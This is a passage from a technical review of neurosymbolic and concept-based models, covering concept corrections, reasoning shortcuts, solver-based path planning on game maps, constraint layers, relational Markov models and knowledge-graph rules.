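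His evidence on corrections is also incomplete, because the extra loss covers only the case in which somebody has corrected every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied the more likely case, in which a person corrects only a few. They trained bird models with 50 concepts and unlabelled extra units, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. The unlabelled units don't change when a person corrects a concept, so the final layer receives combinations that did not occur in training. The same thing can happen without extra units if a person corrects only one of two related concepts, as with "red light" in the image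 of the pedestrian on the empty street.

Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for every correction that increases the error:

penalty = max(0, error after one more correction − error before it), averaged over randomly chosen corrections.

This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average worst increase in the loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. The remaining harm is small, but someone correcting one concept in one image can't tell whether that correction is harmful.

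### What a labelled concept responds to

Labels ensure that a concept is usually right on images like those in the training set, but not that it is right for the intended reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) examined models for the same two tasks with saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences an output. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary, even an accurate concept detector did not necessarily rely only on the part of the image that shows the concept. He also cites work from 2025 in which concept values did not reflect where the concept was in the image.

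To remove noise from the bird labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, a crow whose wings are out of sight is still labelled "black wings". A network can score well on such labels by recognising the crow from its beak and reporting everything that is true of crows. It would then be inferring the wing colour from the species, even though the explanation presents the wing colour as a reason for predicting the species.

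Koh and colleagues also tested the models with misleading backgrounds. They edited the photographs so that each species always appeared in one type of place during training and a different type during testing. The standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the bottleneck models between 48% and 50% of the time. The concepts helped because many species in different places share them. But the bottleneck models got about 7% of the concepts wrong, or about eight per bird, compared with about four per bird on the ordinary photographs. Some of the concept detectors had probably learned to use the background too.

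### Learning the concepts and the final layer together

Human labels for every concept are expensive, so some systems learn both the concepts and the final layer from the answers. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case. If α(g) again stands for the network's output for the true concepts g, β now for the learned final layer and β* for the correct rule, training on answers requires only that

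β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data.

The concepts no longer have fixed names, so a model can still have the intended meaning if its concepts are in a different order or have "true" and "false" swapped. Each learned concept must match exactly one true concept apart from these changes, and the final layer must undo the changes before applying the correct rule. Any other combination of concepts and final layer that fits the data perfectly is a joint reasoning shortcut.

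There are many more of these than with a fixed rule. In the driving example with two concepts, 27 readings fit when the rule is given. If the final layer is free as well, we can count the pairs by the number s of concept combinations that this layer maps to "stop". The three scenes that require a stop can each use any of those s combinations, and the empty road can use any of the other 4 − s:

- s = 1: 4 final layers × 1³ × 3 = 12 pairs
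- s = 2: 6 final layers × 2³ × 2 = 96 pairs
- s = 3: 4 final layers × 3³ × 1 = 108 pairs

That makes 216 pairs that get every decision right. Only eight of them have the intended meaning, because the two concepts can come in either order and each can be replaced by its opposite.

The learned layer can also be wrong about cases missing from the training data. In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a system has to classify the sum of two handwritten digits as odd or even. The training data contains even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. A model can fit all of this data by reducing each digit to 0 if even and 1 if odd, then subtracting the second number from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is wrong. Labelling every digit would not fully solve the problem, because the final layer could still learn that a sum is odd only when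 the first digit is odd and the second even. A written rule for addition covers the missing pairs, which concept labels alone can't do.

They prove that, under suitable assumptions, training recovers both parts if no other clear-cut pair of concepts and final layer fits the training data. This is the same condition as in digit addition, but it is harder to meet here because there are more unknowns. The assumptions include that the input always determines the true concepts and that the true concepts always determine the answer. In their experiments, the usual remedies for shortcuts often failed to meet the condition, even in combination.

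### Concepts from pretrained models

The labels could instead come from large models pretrained on huge collections of text and images. Label-free concept bottlenecks use such models to propose concepts and detect them in the training images. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) go further and train nothing. They prompt a pretrained model in plain language for the symbols and pass its output to an ordinary program. Their main argument, about grounding, is that a pretrained model has learned words such as "oblong" from general use and not from a program's answers.

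The best prompted system beat the best trained one on two of five tasks, by 39 percentage points on family relationships described in text and by 15 on questions about scenes with simple objects. The trained system led by 11 points on sums of five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten formulas and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. Larger pretrained models did better, and the ones tested were from 2024 and early 2025, so the gaps on those three tasks have probably narrowed. Prompting was also less sensitive to disturbed inputs. A little random noise in the images lowered the score on the formulas by 21 points for the trained system and by only six for the prompted one.

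Stein and colleagues then looked at the cases that only the trained system had got right. Where they could check its symbols, it had got at least one wrong in most of these cases. Its symbols were all correct in 0% of the cases about family relationships, 14% of those about scenes and 16% of those about leaves. Much of its lead on the leaves was therefore not due to better perception.

The figure for leaves comes from a study in which human participants judged from the photographs whether the trained system's concepts were right. They rejected its description of the leaf's edge in 58.8% of cases, its shape in 60.0% and its texture in 46.7%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with each other was only 0.32 for edge, 0.34 for shape and 0.05 for texture. The results for edge and shape are therefore tentative, and the result for texture tells us very little. If people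 can't see in a photograph whether a leaf is smooth or glossy, "glossy" is a poor explanation of an answer from any network. The study didn't test whether reading the concepts helps people predict the system's errors or make better decisions.

The main objection to label-free bottlenecks, raised by Marra and colleagues, is that they may inherit semantic mismatches from the pretrained model along with its useful knowledge. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own evaluations, so their concepts must be leaving something out. These models also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that covers the field. For the knee X-rays, the pretrained model would already have to be able to recognize a bone spur, and a hospital that wanted to check this would still need radiologists to label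 some of the images.

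## Path planning on maps: valid routes and hidden costs

The symbols so far have had names that a person could use to label an image, such as "red light" or "bone spur". In path planning, they can be numbers that appear nowhere in the training labels. *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, which uses terrain from the video game Warcraft II. The input is a picture of a square map divided into tiles, and the answer is the lowest-cost route from the top left corner to the bottom right. The cost of crossing a tile depends on its terrain. *Casper* lists 0.8 for grass, 1.2 for dirt, 5.3 for forest, 7.7 for mountains and 9.2 for water. The 10,000 training maps come with their lowest-cost routes, but the network never receives the costs.

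A route is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and ends at the goal. It is optimal if no valid route costs less. Some systems predict the cost of every tile and use a solver to find the route. Others predict the route itself and pass it through a layer that makes it connected. Both guarantee a valid route, but they differ in what a person can inspect and in how good the routes are.

### Training through a shortest-path solver

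In the system of Vlastelica and colleagues, a neural network converts an image of the map into a grid of costs, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds the route with the lowest total cost. The algorithm returns a connected route whatever costs the network predicts, so 100% of routes are valid from the start of training.

The difficulty is to train the network through the solver. If a predicted cost changes slightly, the cheapest route usually stays the same, and occasionally it jumps to a completely different one. The derivative of the route with respect to the costs is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Vlastelica and colleagues get a useful gradient by calling the solver a second time. Let w be the predicted costs, y(w) the route the solver returns for them (1 for each tile on the route and 0 for the others), and L the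 loss, here the number of tiles on which the predicted and correct routes differ. Then

w′ = w + λ · ∂L/∂y

gradient for w = −(1/λ) · [y(w) − y(w′)].

The first line raises the costs of tiles off the correct route and lowers the costs of tiles on it, by an amount the designer sets with λ. The second line compares the solver's routes before and after this change. Gradient descent then raises the costs of tiles that are only on the original route and lowers the costs of those only on the new one.

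A two-by-two map is enough to show the calculation. The start and goal are grass, the top right tile is water and the bottom left tile is forest. Without diagonal moves, there are two routes, and the correct one goes through the forest (0.8 + 5.3 + 0.8 = 6.9, against 10.8 through the water). Suppose the untrained network predicts 2 for each grass tile, 3 for water and 4 for forest.

1. The solver goes through the water, because 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 is less than 8.
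2. With λ = 1, the changed costs are 1 for each grass tile, 4 for water and 3 for forest.
3. The second call goes through the forest, because 5 is less than 6.
4. The gradient is +1 for forest, −1 for water and 0 for the grass tiles, which lie on both routes.
5. If training could adjust the costs directly, four steps of size 0.15 would bring forest down to 3.4 and water up to 3.6. The solver would then choose the correct route.

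With λ = 0.4, the changed costs would be 3.4 for water and 3.6 for forest. The second call would return the same wrong route, so the gradient would be zero. Vlastelica and colleagues therefore recommend a λ large enough to noticeably change the costs given to the solver, and used 20 for the maps. They prove that their formula gives the exact gradient of a continuous function that replaces the jumps in the loss with slopes. With a larger λ, this function has slopes in more places but follows the original loss less closely.

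The table gives the percentage of test maps for which the predicted route was optimal. The plain network is a ResNet-18, a common image network, and it predicts the tiles of the route directly.

| Grid | Network with solver | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 12 | 96.0 | 23.0 |
| 18 × 18 | 94.4 | 0.7 |
| 24 × 24 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| 30 × 30 | 94.0 | 0.0 |

The plain network got at least 95.6% of the training maps right at every size, so it had mostly memorised them. When the solver's route is not optimal, its cost may still be very close to the minimum. *Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations* (2021) replaces the solver with a smoothed version that has ordinary derivatives. Its routes matched the correct one exactly on 88.4% of the 12 × 12 maps, but their cost was on average 0.014% above the minimum.

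I-MLE, a method by Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi (2021), adds random noise to the costs before calling the solver. The same map can then lead to different routes, with lower-cost routes more likely, so the system represents a probability distribution over routes. Sahoo, Paulus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* that I-MLE gets its gradient from the same comparison of two solver calls. Their method drops the second call and passes the derivative of the loss directly to the costs with its sign reversed. It performs about as well on several tasks, but not all.

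### Can a person read the cost map?

The grid of costs looks like a good explanation of the route. A person could colour the tiles by cost, see that the route avoids a high-cost lake, and check the solver's arithmetic. The explanation is faithful, as defined in the first section, because the picture affects the route only through the costs. The costs may still not represent what they appear to, which is again a question of grounding.

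In the small example, training stops with learned costs of 3.4 for forest and 3.6 for water, because the second call then returns the same route as the first. The true costs are 5.3 and 9.2. The network has learned that water costs more than forest but not how much more, because only their order affects the route on this map. It has learned nothing about the costs of the start and the goal, since every route includes them.

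Other maps give more information about the costs, as additional sums did about the digits in digit addition, but each route gives inequalities instead of an equation. Suppose the only way to avoid a water tile is to cross one forest tile and two grass tiles. At the true costs, this detour totals 6.9 and the water tile 9.2, so the detour is the better route. At the learned costs, the detour totals 2 + 3.4 + 2 = 7.4 and the water tile only 3.6, so the planner would cross the water. Training on a map with this choice would force the network to correct its costs.

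Enough such choices can determine the ratios between terrains quite accurately. If the correct routes cross five grass tiles to avoid one forest tile, but not seven, forest must cost between five and seven times as much as grass. If they cross 12 grass tiles to avoid two forest tiles, but not 14, the ratio must be between six and seven (it is actually 6.6). This reasoning assumes the network gives all forest tiles the same cost. A tile that no sensible route would cross could have almost any high cost without changing the route.

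However, no number of cheapest routes can determine the scale of the costs, because multiplying every cost by ten leaves the cheapest route unchanged. Sahoo and colleagues describe the cost maps that lead to a given route as a cone, which contains all positive multiples of each of its members. At the tip of the cone, all costs are zero and every route ties, so small disturbances decide the outcome. Sahoo and colleagues call the drift towards this point during training cost collapse. They counter it by rescaling the costs to a fixed overall size, which makes them more stable but does not recover the true costs. They also add noise during training to push the network away from near-ties such as 3.4 and 3.6.

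The unknown scale of the learned costs matters when a person wants to add a specific amount, such as a toll of 3 on a bridge. The solver adds exactly 3, but if the learned costs are half the true ones, this has the effect of a toll of 6. The scale doesn't matter for seeing which areas the system treats as expensive, or for closing the bridge by giving it an enormous cost.

There is little published evidence on how well the learned costs match the true ones. Vlastelica and colleagues report only how often the routes are optimal. *DataSP* (Lahoud, Schaffernicht and Stork, 2024) shows predicted Warcraft costs beside the true ones, so readers can compare them by eye. A numerical comparison would be easy, because the public dataset contains the true cost of every tile, as described in *Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers* (Dalle, Baty and colleagues, 2022). Researchers could rescale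 each predicted map to fit the true one as closely as possible and report the remaining error. Unusually, measuring concept accuracy here would need no extra labelling.

A second experiment by Vlastelica and colleagues does include such a comparison. Given a set of national flags, the system must find the shortest round trip through the countries' capitals. The network places each capital on a globe, and a solver finds the trip. The training labels never include a location, yet the learned positions were on average 11 to 69 kilometres from the real ones, depending on the number of flags per example. Before measuring, the researchers had to rotate or reflect the learned globe to match the real one, because neither operation changes the distances between capitals. The scale couldn't drift here because the globe has a fixed size.

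This is the strongest evidence in this section that training on answers alone can produce accurate hidden values. The training probably worked because each capital appeared in many different trips, so its position had to satisfy many comparisons. Even so, it needed help because the network could make progress with nearly all the cities in one place, so the researchers temporarily added a force that pushed the cities apart.

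Richer data could also make the Warcraft costs easier to interpret. Lahoud and colleagues train on many routes per map, with different starting points and destinations, so the routes cover more tiles. Their model also allows travellers to choose a more expensive route sometimes. The probability of a route is proportional to e^(−β · cost), where the designer chooses β. If there are two routes and travellers take the more expensive one 27% of the time, the difference in cost must be 1/β. Doubling all the costs would change this percentage, so the data can also determine the scale of the costs, provided that people really choose this way. If the designer already has rough costs, such as the distances between points, the method can also penalise the network for straying too far from them.

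### Predicting the route and making it connected

Alternatively, the network can predict the route directly. A plain network decides separately whether each possible step belongs to the route, and nothing ensures that the chosen steps connect. Suppose two ways around a lake are equally good. The network may give the steps on both sides a probability of about one half, and rounding then keeps both sides, neither, or a few fragments of each.

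Ahmed and colleagues put their semantic probabilistic layer, which gives every invalid output a probability of zero, after such a network. This is possible because they compile the rules into a circuit. The path rule would have trillions of clauses if it were written as a list of alternatives. A second circuit represents the layer's learned distribution over outputs. In its simplest form, this distribution is a weighted mixture of several independent predictions, so one component can give more probability to the left side of the lake and another to the right. If the two circuits break the problem down in the same way, the calculation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

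On 12 × 12 maps, all of the layer's routes were valid and 78.2% matched the correct route exactly. For the plain network, 56.9% were valid and 55.0% matched. The semantic loss raised these figures to 61.2% and 59.4%. It had raised validity by 68 percentage points on the 4 × 4 grid in the first section, so its effect on a small problem was a poor guide to its effect on a larger one. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), a survey of methods that train predictions for use in a solver, explains that these results are not comparable with those of Vlastelica and colleagues, whose routes could also move diagonally.

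*Casper* presents a layer for much larger problems. It works on maps as follows.

1. The researchers write the route as a list of positions, one for each tick of a clock. The first position is the start, the last is the goal, and each position must be next to the one before it. A route that arrives early waits at the goal.
2. A program compiles these rules once, working backwards from the last position. At each position it excludes every choice that would make it impossible to satisfy the later rules, such as a tile from which the goal is too far away to reach in the remaining time.
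3. For a new map, the network gives every tile a score, and the layer goes through the positions in order. If the tile with the highest score is allowed, the layer keeps it. Otherwise it picks the allowed tile with the highest score and shifts just enough probability to put that tile first.
4. The program removes any loops from the finished route.

The shift in the third step is a projection, which moves the probabilities to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. Suppose a variable has three values with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first value is allowed. The layer averages the first two probabilities, then moves a margin of 0.005 from the second to the first, which gives 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. To save time, it uses a formula that sometimes changes the probabilities more than necessary, but the researchers prove that this never affects which value it picks.

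Each choice is the nearest allowed one given the earlier choices, but the whole route may not be the nearest valid route. Suppose two routes lead to the goal. The first tile scores 0.6 on route A and 0.4 on route B, and the second scores 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. The layer chooses route A and then has to take the tile that scores 0.1, even though route B scores much better overall.

The compilation can take exponential time. The exponent depends on how many earlier variables the rules connect to a given variable, either directly or through later ones. On the maps, each position is connected only to the one before it, which keeps the compilation fast. A rule against visiting a tile twice would connect every position to every other, which may be why the researchers allow loops at first and remove them afterwards.

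### Valid is not the same as cheapest

The researchers trained each system on 10,000 maps and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. The table gives percentages of the test maps, averaged over five runs. "Near-optimal" routes cost at most 10% more than the best route and include the optimal ones.

| System | 12 × 12: valid | optimal | near-optimal | 30 × 30: valid | optimal | near-optimal |
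|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Layer in training and in use | 100 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 100 | 12.1 | 40.5 |
| Layer added only in use | 100 | 78.3 | 91.6 | 100 | 11.5 | 39.7 |
| Layer in training, then removed | 60.5 | 57.8 | 59.9 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 7.8 |

CCN+, an earlier layer that also guarantees that its constraints are met, found the optimal route on 74.2% of the smaller maps but ran out of time on the larger ones. The layer by Ahmed and colleagues ran out of time even on the smaller maps. This set-up allows routes of up to 143 steps, whereas the layer's developers had limited route length. Of the methods that apply the rules only approximately, two finished on the larger maps, and about 6% of their routes were valid.

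As on the 4-by-4 grid, a single wrong step can break a route. The plain network gets 98.3% of the 264 possible steps right on the small maps, which still leaves four or five mistakes. On the large maps it gets 97.5% of 1,740 steps right, which leaves more than 40 mistakes. The new layer makes the chosen steps fit together into a route, but its step scores are slightly lower (98.1% and 97.1%).

How much that helps depends on how close the network's routes already were to correct. On the small maps, adding the layer to a trained network repairs the 37.5% of routes that were invalid and raises the share of optimal routes by 18.6 points. Assuming the layer doesn't change routes that were already valid, about half of the repaired routes are optimal, compared with about one in 15 on the large maps. Nearly 60% of the routes on the large maps exceed the optimal cost by more than 10%, although all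 of them satisfy the specification.

The constraint guarantees that every route is valid, but validity is only part of what the user wants. A program that always went along the top edge of the map and then down the right side would also score 100% for validity.

With the solver in the middle, 94.0% of the routes on 30 × 30 maps were optimal. The gap between 94.0% and 12.1% is too large to ignore, although the figures come from different versions of the task and aren't exactly comparable. The likely reason for the gap is that Dijkstra's algorithm finds the cheapest connected route for the predicted costs, so the network only has to recognise terrain. The layer ensures only that the route is connected, so the network has to learn from examples which connected route is cheapest.

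*Casper* leaves solver-based methods out of its comparison for this reason, describing them as strong but task-specific. This is fair in a study of general-purpose layers, since many problems have rules but no known objective or efficient solver. But a solver is the better choice for someone who needs routes. Even finding the valid route with the highest product of tile scores would be a shortest-path problem, with the negative logarithm of each score as the tile's cost.

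### What the network learns from the layer

The last two rows of the table help distinguish what the layer does from what the network has learned. Adding the layer to a finished network gives 78.3% optimal routes on the small maps, almost as many as training with it (78.7%). A person can therefore control the output with a new rule without retraining the network. But when the researchers trained with the layer and then removed it, only 60.5% of the routes were valid and 57.8% optimal, no better than for the plain network. The network had not learned to draw connected routes, presumably because the layer always connected them during training. On the large maps, 9.4% of its routes were valid after the layer was removed, slightly more than the plain network's 6.4%.

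The gradient is part of the explanation. When the layer changes a prediction, it averages some of the probabilities, so the training signal no longer differs between them. The researchers restored the missing signal by adding a penalty on the distance between the network's prediction and the layer's correction, but this raised the share of optimal routes by only about one percentage point on either map size.

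Their experiments with handwritten digits show a similar pattern. The training data labelled both the digits and their sum, a network predicted both, and the layer made the predictions agree. For sums of 16 images, the share of correct sums rose from 4.3% without the layer to 84.0% when it was added after training, and to 85.8% when it was also used during training. Digit accuracy hardly changed across the three setups (98.8%, 98.9% and 99.0%). Training with the layer reduced the average size of its corrections from 0.9 to 0.3, so the network's predictions came closer to satisfying the rule but were barely more accurate.

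These results are evidence against the idea that enforcing a rule will by itself give a network better internal concepts. They don't settle the question, because the study compared outputs and did not measure interpretability. The researchers explicitly leave concept-based interpretability and reasoning shortcuts to other work. On the maps there is no concept to examine, since the network goes straight from the picture to the steps of the route. A person could list the steps that the layer overruled and the rule behind each correction. That would explain why the route is connected, but not why it goes, for example, north of a lake rather than south.

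The lack of an intermediate cost map also limits what a person can change. Both systems learn only from routes between the same two corners. If the destination moves, the solver can find a new route using the costs the network has already predicted, and the route will be good if those costs are accurate. The layer can be recompiled to enforce the new destination, but the network's scores still favour tiles on the way to the old one.

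## Relational models: rules about objects in a game and in a knowledge graph

The layer that keeps routes connected works with the tiles of one particular grid, so a larger map needs a new compilation. A relational rule uses variables that can stand for any object, and it states how the objects have to be related. De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*, give this example from a game:

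hit(P, M) :- player_at(P, L), monster_at(M, L).

The sign ":-" means "if", the comma between the two conditions means "and", and capital letters are variables. The rule means that a monster M hits a player P if both are at the same location L. With one player and one monster on a 10-by-10 grid, this line covers 100 cases, one for each square. With two monsters on a 15-by-15 grid, the same line covers 450 cases.

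If a network gives only probabilities for where the player and the monster are, the probability of a hit is a weighted sum like the one in the driving example.

### Rules with gaps for a network to fill

De Smet and colleagues apply such rules over time. In a Markov model, the state of the world at each step depends only on the state just before it and, in this game, on the player's move. Ten positions on a grid of 100 squares can form 100¹⁰ sequences, but the model only has to work out the next step, which makes long sequences manageable. VAEL, an older neurosymbolic system, could not process a single ten-step sequence on a 3-by-3 grid within six hours. On larger grids, the new model took about a quarter of a second for a training step on a whole batch of sequences.

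The experiments use two tasks built with MiniHack, a toolkit for making small worlds from the dungeon game NetHack. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a square grid.

| | Generating images | Predicting the agent's death |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The first image and the moves | The agent's starting coordinates and the moves |
| Given as rules | The effect of each move | The effect of each move, the reach and damage of an attack, and when the agent dies |
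| Learned | Locating the agent in the first image and drawing the later ones | How enemies move and how often their attacks succeed |

In the second task, enemies attack from any neighbouring square. The agent starts with 12 health points and each hit removes one to four, so killing the agent takes at least three hits. The training data also includes the steps at which the agent was hit.

1. It starts with a probability for every square. For the agent in the first task, these come from a network that looks at the image. The enemies in the second task could be anywhere, so every square is equally likely.
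2. It draws a number of samples, each of which is a complete guess about where everything is.
3. For each sample, it calculates the exact probabilities of the possible next states, given the rules, the network's predictions and what happened at that step.
4. It draws the next state from these probabilities and repeats the process. The predicted probability of death is the share of samples in which the agent dies.

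The third step is the new one. Suppose an enemy moves next to the agent with probability 0.5, and an attack from there succeeds with probability 0.6. If the agent was hit, the enemy must be next to it. If the agent wasn't hit, the probability that the enemy is next to it falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A conventional method, the particle filter, would first draw the next state for each sample, then discard the samples that don't fit the observation and duplicate the others. This abrupt selection blocks the derivatives needed for training. De Smet and colleagues avoid it by taking the observation into account before they draw the next state.

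### What carries over to a larger world

A separate classifier scored the generated images by locating the agent in each one. The comparison model was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. On a 5-by-5 grid, the model with rules put the agent in the right place 97.2% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the transformer. On a 10-by-10 grid, the model with rules scored 89.6% and the transformer 30.6%. A version of the model in which networks replaced the movement rules scored 1.5%. The transformer's images were still closer to the real ones pixel by pixel, because the agent covers only one square and misplacing it barely changes the average pixel error. The movement rules are exact, so the model with rules must have misplaced the agent in about 10% of the larger images because of errors in the networks that read and draw the images, or in the classifier that scored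 them.

For the second task, the researchers trained on ten-step games with one enemy on a 10-by-10 grid, then tested on larger grids, longer games and two enemies. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on deaths and its accuracy on survivals, so guessing scores 50%.

| Grid | Steps | Enemies | Games ending in death | Transformer | Model with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
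| 10 × 10 (training) | 10 | 1 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 64.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 2 | 60.9 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 1 | 89.0 | 50.4 | 67.7 |
| 10 × 10 | 20 | 2 | 99.0 | 16.1 | 57.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 1 | 9.9 | 78.5 | 57.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 2 | 32.1 | 67.9 | 75.6 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 1 | 75.1 | 50.5 | 71.9 |
| 15 × 15 | 20 | 2 | 96.7 | 41.5 | 77.1 |

The transformer scores higher on the training setting and on the larger grid when nothing else changes, while the model with rules scores higher in the other six settings. De Smet and colleagues point out that the transformer still does well where deaths are about as rare as in training, which suggests that it partly learned how often agents die. The most imbalanced setting is weak evidence either way, because only about 1% of its games end in survival and half of the score depends on those few games.

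The model carries over to larger grids because its network predicts which of eight directions an enemy will move in, and a rule turns that direction into a new position. The version without rules predicts the new square directly, so it can't handle a grid with more squares than it was built for. The same rules and network apply to a second enemy, assuming all enemies behave alike. But the two losses show that relational rules don't make up for poor estimates of the enemy's behaviour.

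### A forbidden area added after training

A person can also add a rule to the model after training. De Smet and colleagues took the trained image generator and, without retraining it, forbade the agent from entering the area to the right of its starting position. The constraint is hard because forbidden positions get probability zero. In the sequence they show, the agent stays in the permitted area whenever the next move would take it out, then carries out the remaining moves.

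However, this demonstration consists of one generated sequence, and the paper doesn't report how often the drawn agent obeyed such constraints or how they affected the images. The new rule also has to do more than ban squares. If "right" can lead only to a forbidden square, removing that square leaves no possible next state, so the rule must also specify that the agent stays where it is, as it would in front of a wall.

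The guarantee covers only the agent's symbolic position, and how much this matters depends on the rule. If the network misreads the starting position by one column, the agent still obeys a limit measured from the start, because the limit shifts by the same amount. A fixed hazard, such as a pit in column 6, doesn't shift, so the agent in the image could walk into the pit while the model records it as safely beside the pit.

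### Is the model more interpretable?

De Smet and colleagues say they show that their models are "more interpretable". The best support is the architecture. In the generation task, the agent's later positions depend only on the starting position, the moves and the written rules, so a person can follow each step. The paper also shows inconsistent sequences from the other models, in which the agent appears in several places at once or jumps across the grid. However, no experiment tests whether people understand the model with rules better or can predict its mistakes.

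Much of the meaning came from the designers, who defined the squares, the four moves and the effect of each move. For the second task, they also defined health, damage and the reach of an attack. The model had to learn in training which square the agent starts on and how the enemies behave, and the scores don't directly show whether it learned either correctly.

The movement rules alone can't determine the agent's position. If the first network placed every agent one column too far to the right and the drawing network shifted it back, all the moves would have their proper effect and all the images would look right. Only a move into a wall could reveal the error, so it matters whether the training data included positions. De Smet and colleagues describe the training data as sequences of images and moves. But *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues,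 2026) states that the task also provided the agent's final position, which would rule out such a shift.

The enemies raise a similar problem. An enemy that gets next to the agent 50% of the time and succeeds in 60% of its attacks hits the agent as often as one that gets there 75% of the time and succeeds in 40%. Longer sequences contain more information, but nobody compared the learned behaviour with the real one. A person can read the probability that the network predicts for each direction, but not how the network arrived at it.

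### More rules in place of position labels

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether detailed rules can supply the meaning when nobody labels positions. In their hardest game, an agent has to step on a button to open a door, then reach a goal in the next room without touching lava. The only labels for each training game are whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it touched lava and whether the door opened. The rules provide the remaining information. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays in place, the square to its right must contain a wall. There must also be exactly one agent, one goal and one button.

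With these rules, the network learned to recognise nearly all the objects correctly in every square, even from 200 games. The model by De Smet and colleagues, given the same rules and labels, learned to recognise only some of the objects. The successful system trains with a fuzzy relaxation, and it recognised the objects poorly without extra measures. For example, a network can satisfy the rule about the wall by predicting that there is no agent anywhere, so the researchers stopped this rule from changing the network's predictions of where the agent is.

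This system also allows a much more thorough test of changing a rule after training. In the test, the door opened and closed at every step once the agent had pressed the button, and only the rules that describe how the world changes were replaced. The system then found a working plan in 94.9% of test games, compared with 7.2% for a neural model that learns the dynamics from data. There was no way to give the neural model the new door rule, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to replace a rule. The approach also assumes that somebody can write down the complete rules of the world, which is realistic for a game but rarely outside one.

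### When the model learns the rules

In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) present a system that must learn the rules instead of being given them. It receives images of a robot stacking blocks, the names of the robot's actions and a full description of the final state. From these it has to learn, for example, that picking up any block x requires an empty hand and results in the robot holding x. For each type of fact, it classifies each action as requiring the fact, making it true, making it false or being unrelated to it.

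Across six domains, the system correctly classified all 90 relations between an action and a fact that matters to it, while an earlier system, ROSAME-I, got 87. When the researchers hid random parts of the images, the new system got 88 and ROSAME-I got 61. The new system also classified all 18 relevant relations correctly when they trained it with eight blocks instead of five, while ROSAME-I fell from 18 to fewer than eight.

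But of the 101 relations in which the fact is irrelevant, the new system got only about 28 right, compared with 96 for ROSAME-I. A person reading its rules would find many conditions that don't belong. The cause is a reasoning shortcut. If the lights were on every time the robot picked up a block, and stayed on, the data can't show whether the action needs light. A planner using the learned rule might then rule out picking up a block in the dark. The researchers excluded another source of shortcuts by building in that an action can't make a fact true if it is already true. To remove the remaining source, they suggest a preference for fewer conditions or examples in which the irrelevant facts are sometimes false.

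Concept labels help with this problem, as they do in ordinary concept bottlenecks, but an ordinary bottleneck processes one object at a time. It can recognise that a hand shows paper, but to predict whether the player wins, it also needs the other hand. *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) lets concepts and answers refer to several objects. To decide whether Abe is Bart's grandparent, the model considers every person u in turn, combines the concepts "Abe is a parent of u" and "u is a parent of Bart", and keeps the highest score, so the answer is yes if at least one person fits both concepts.

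On rock-paper-scissors, ordinary bottlenecks scored between 53 and 64, while the relational model that learns explicit rules scored 98.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The researchers then disturbed the images so strongly that about half of the concepts were wrong. Correcting both the concepts and the rules raised the relational model's score from 54 to 100. Correcting the concepts didn't help the ordinary bottlenecks, because they still used information from only one hand.

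Barbiero and colleagues also trained models to judge whether each disk in a tower is in the right place. The relational model was almost perfect with three disks, the number used in training, but scored about 85 with seven. The same rule can become less accurate when applied to more objects, because there are more concepts to get wrong.

The learned rules for rock-paper-scissors are correct. For example, paper wins if the other player shows rock. But one of the two rules printed for the towers requires two disks to lie on top of each other and two disks each to be larger than the other, which is impossible in any tower. Anyone can notice this because the rule is readable, but nobody has a reason to look when the score is high. The designers must also specify in advance which concepts about which objects a rule may combine, so here too they supplied part of the structure.

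### Right drug, wrong path

In a knowledge graph, the facts are labelled links between named objects, for example from a drug to a protein that it activates. The names are given, so no network has to ground them in images. A relational rule is then a chain of links. DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, used such chains to predict which biological processes a drug affects, and how. One of their rules is

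induces(Drug, Process) ⇐ upregulates(Drug, A) ∧ interacts(A, B) ∧ participates(B, Process),

where A and B are proteins. An anti-inflammatory drug, cortisone acetate, is an example. It activates a receptor, which acts on the protein COX, which takes part in inflammation.

Their system trains an agent to walk from a drug to a process in at most four steps. The reward for a walk is

1 + λ × (weight of the rule that the path follows), if it ends at a correct process, and 0 otherwise.

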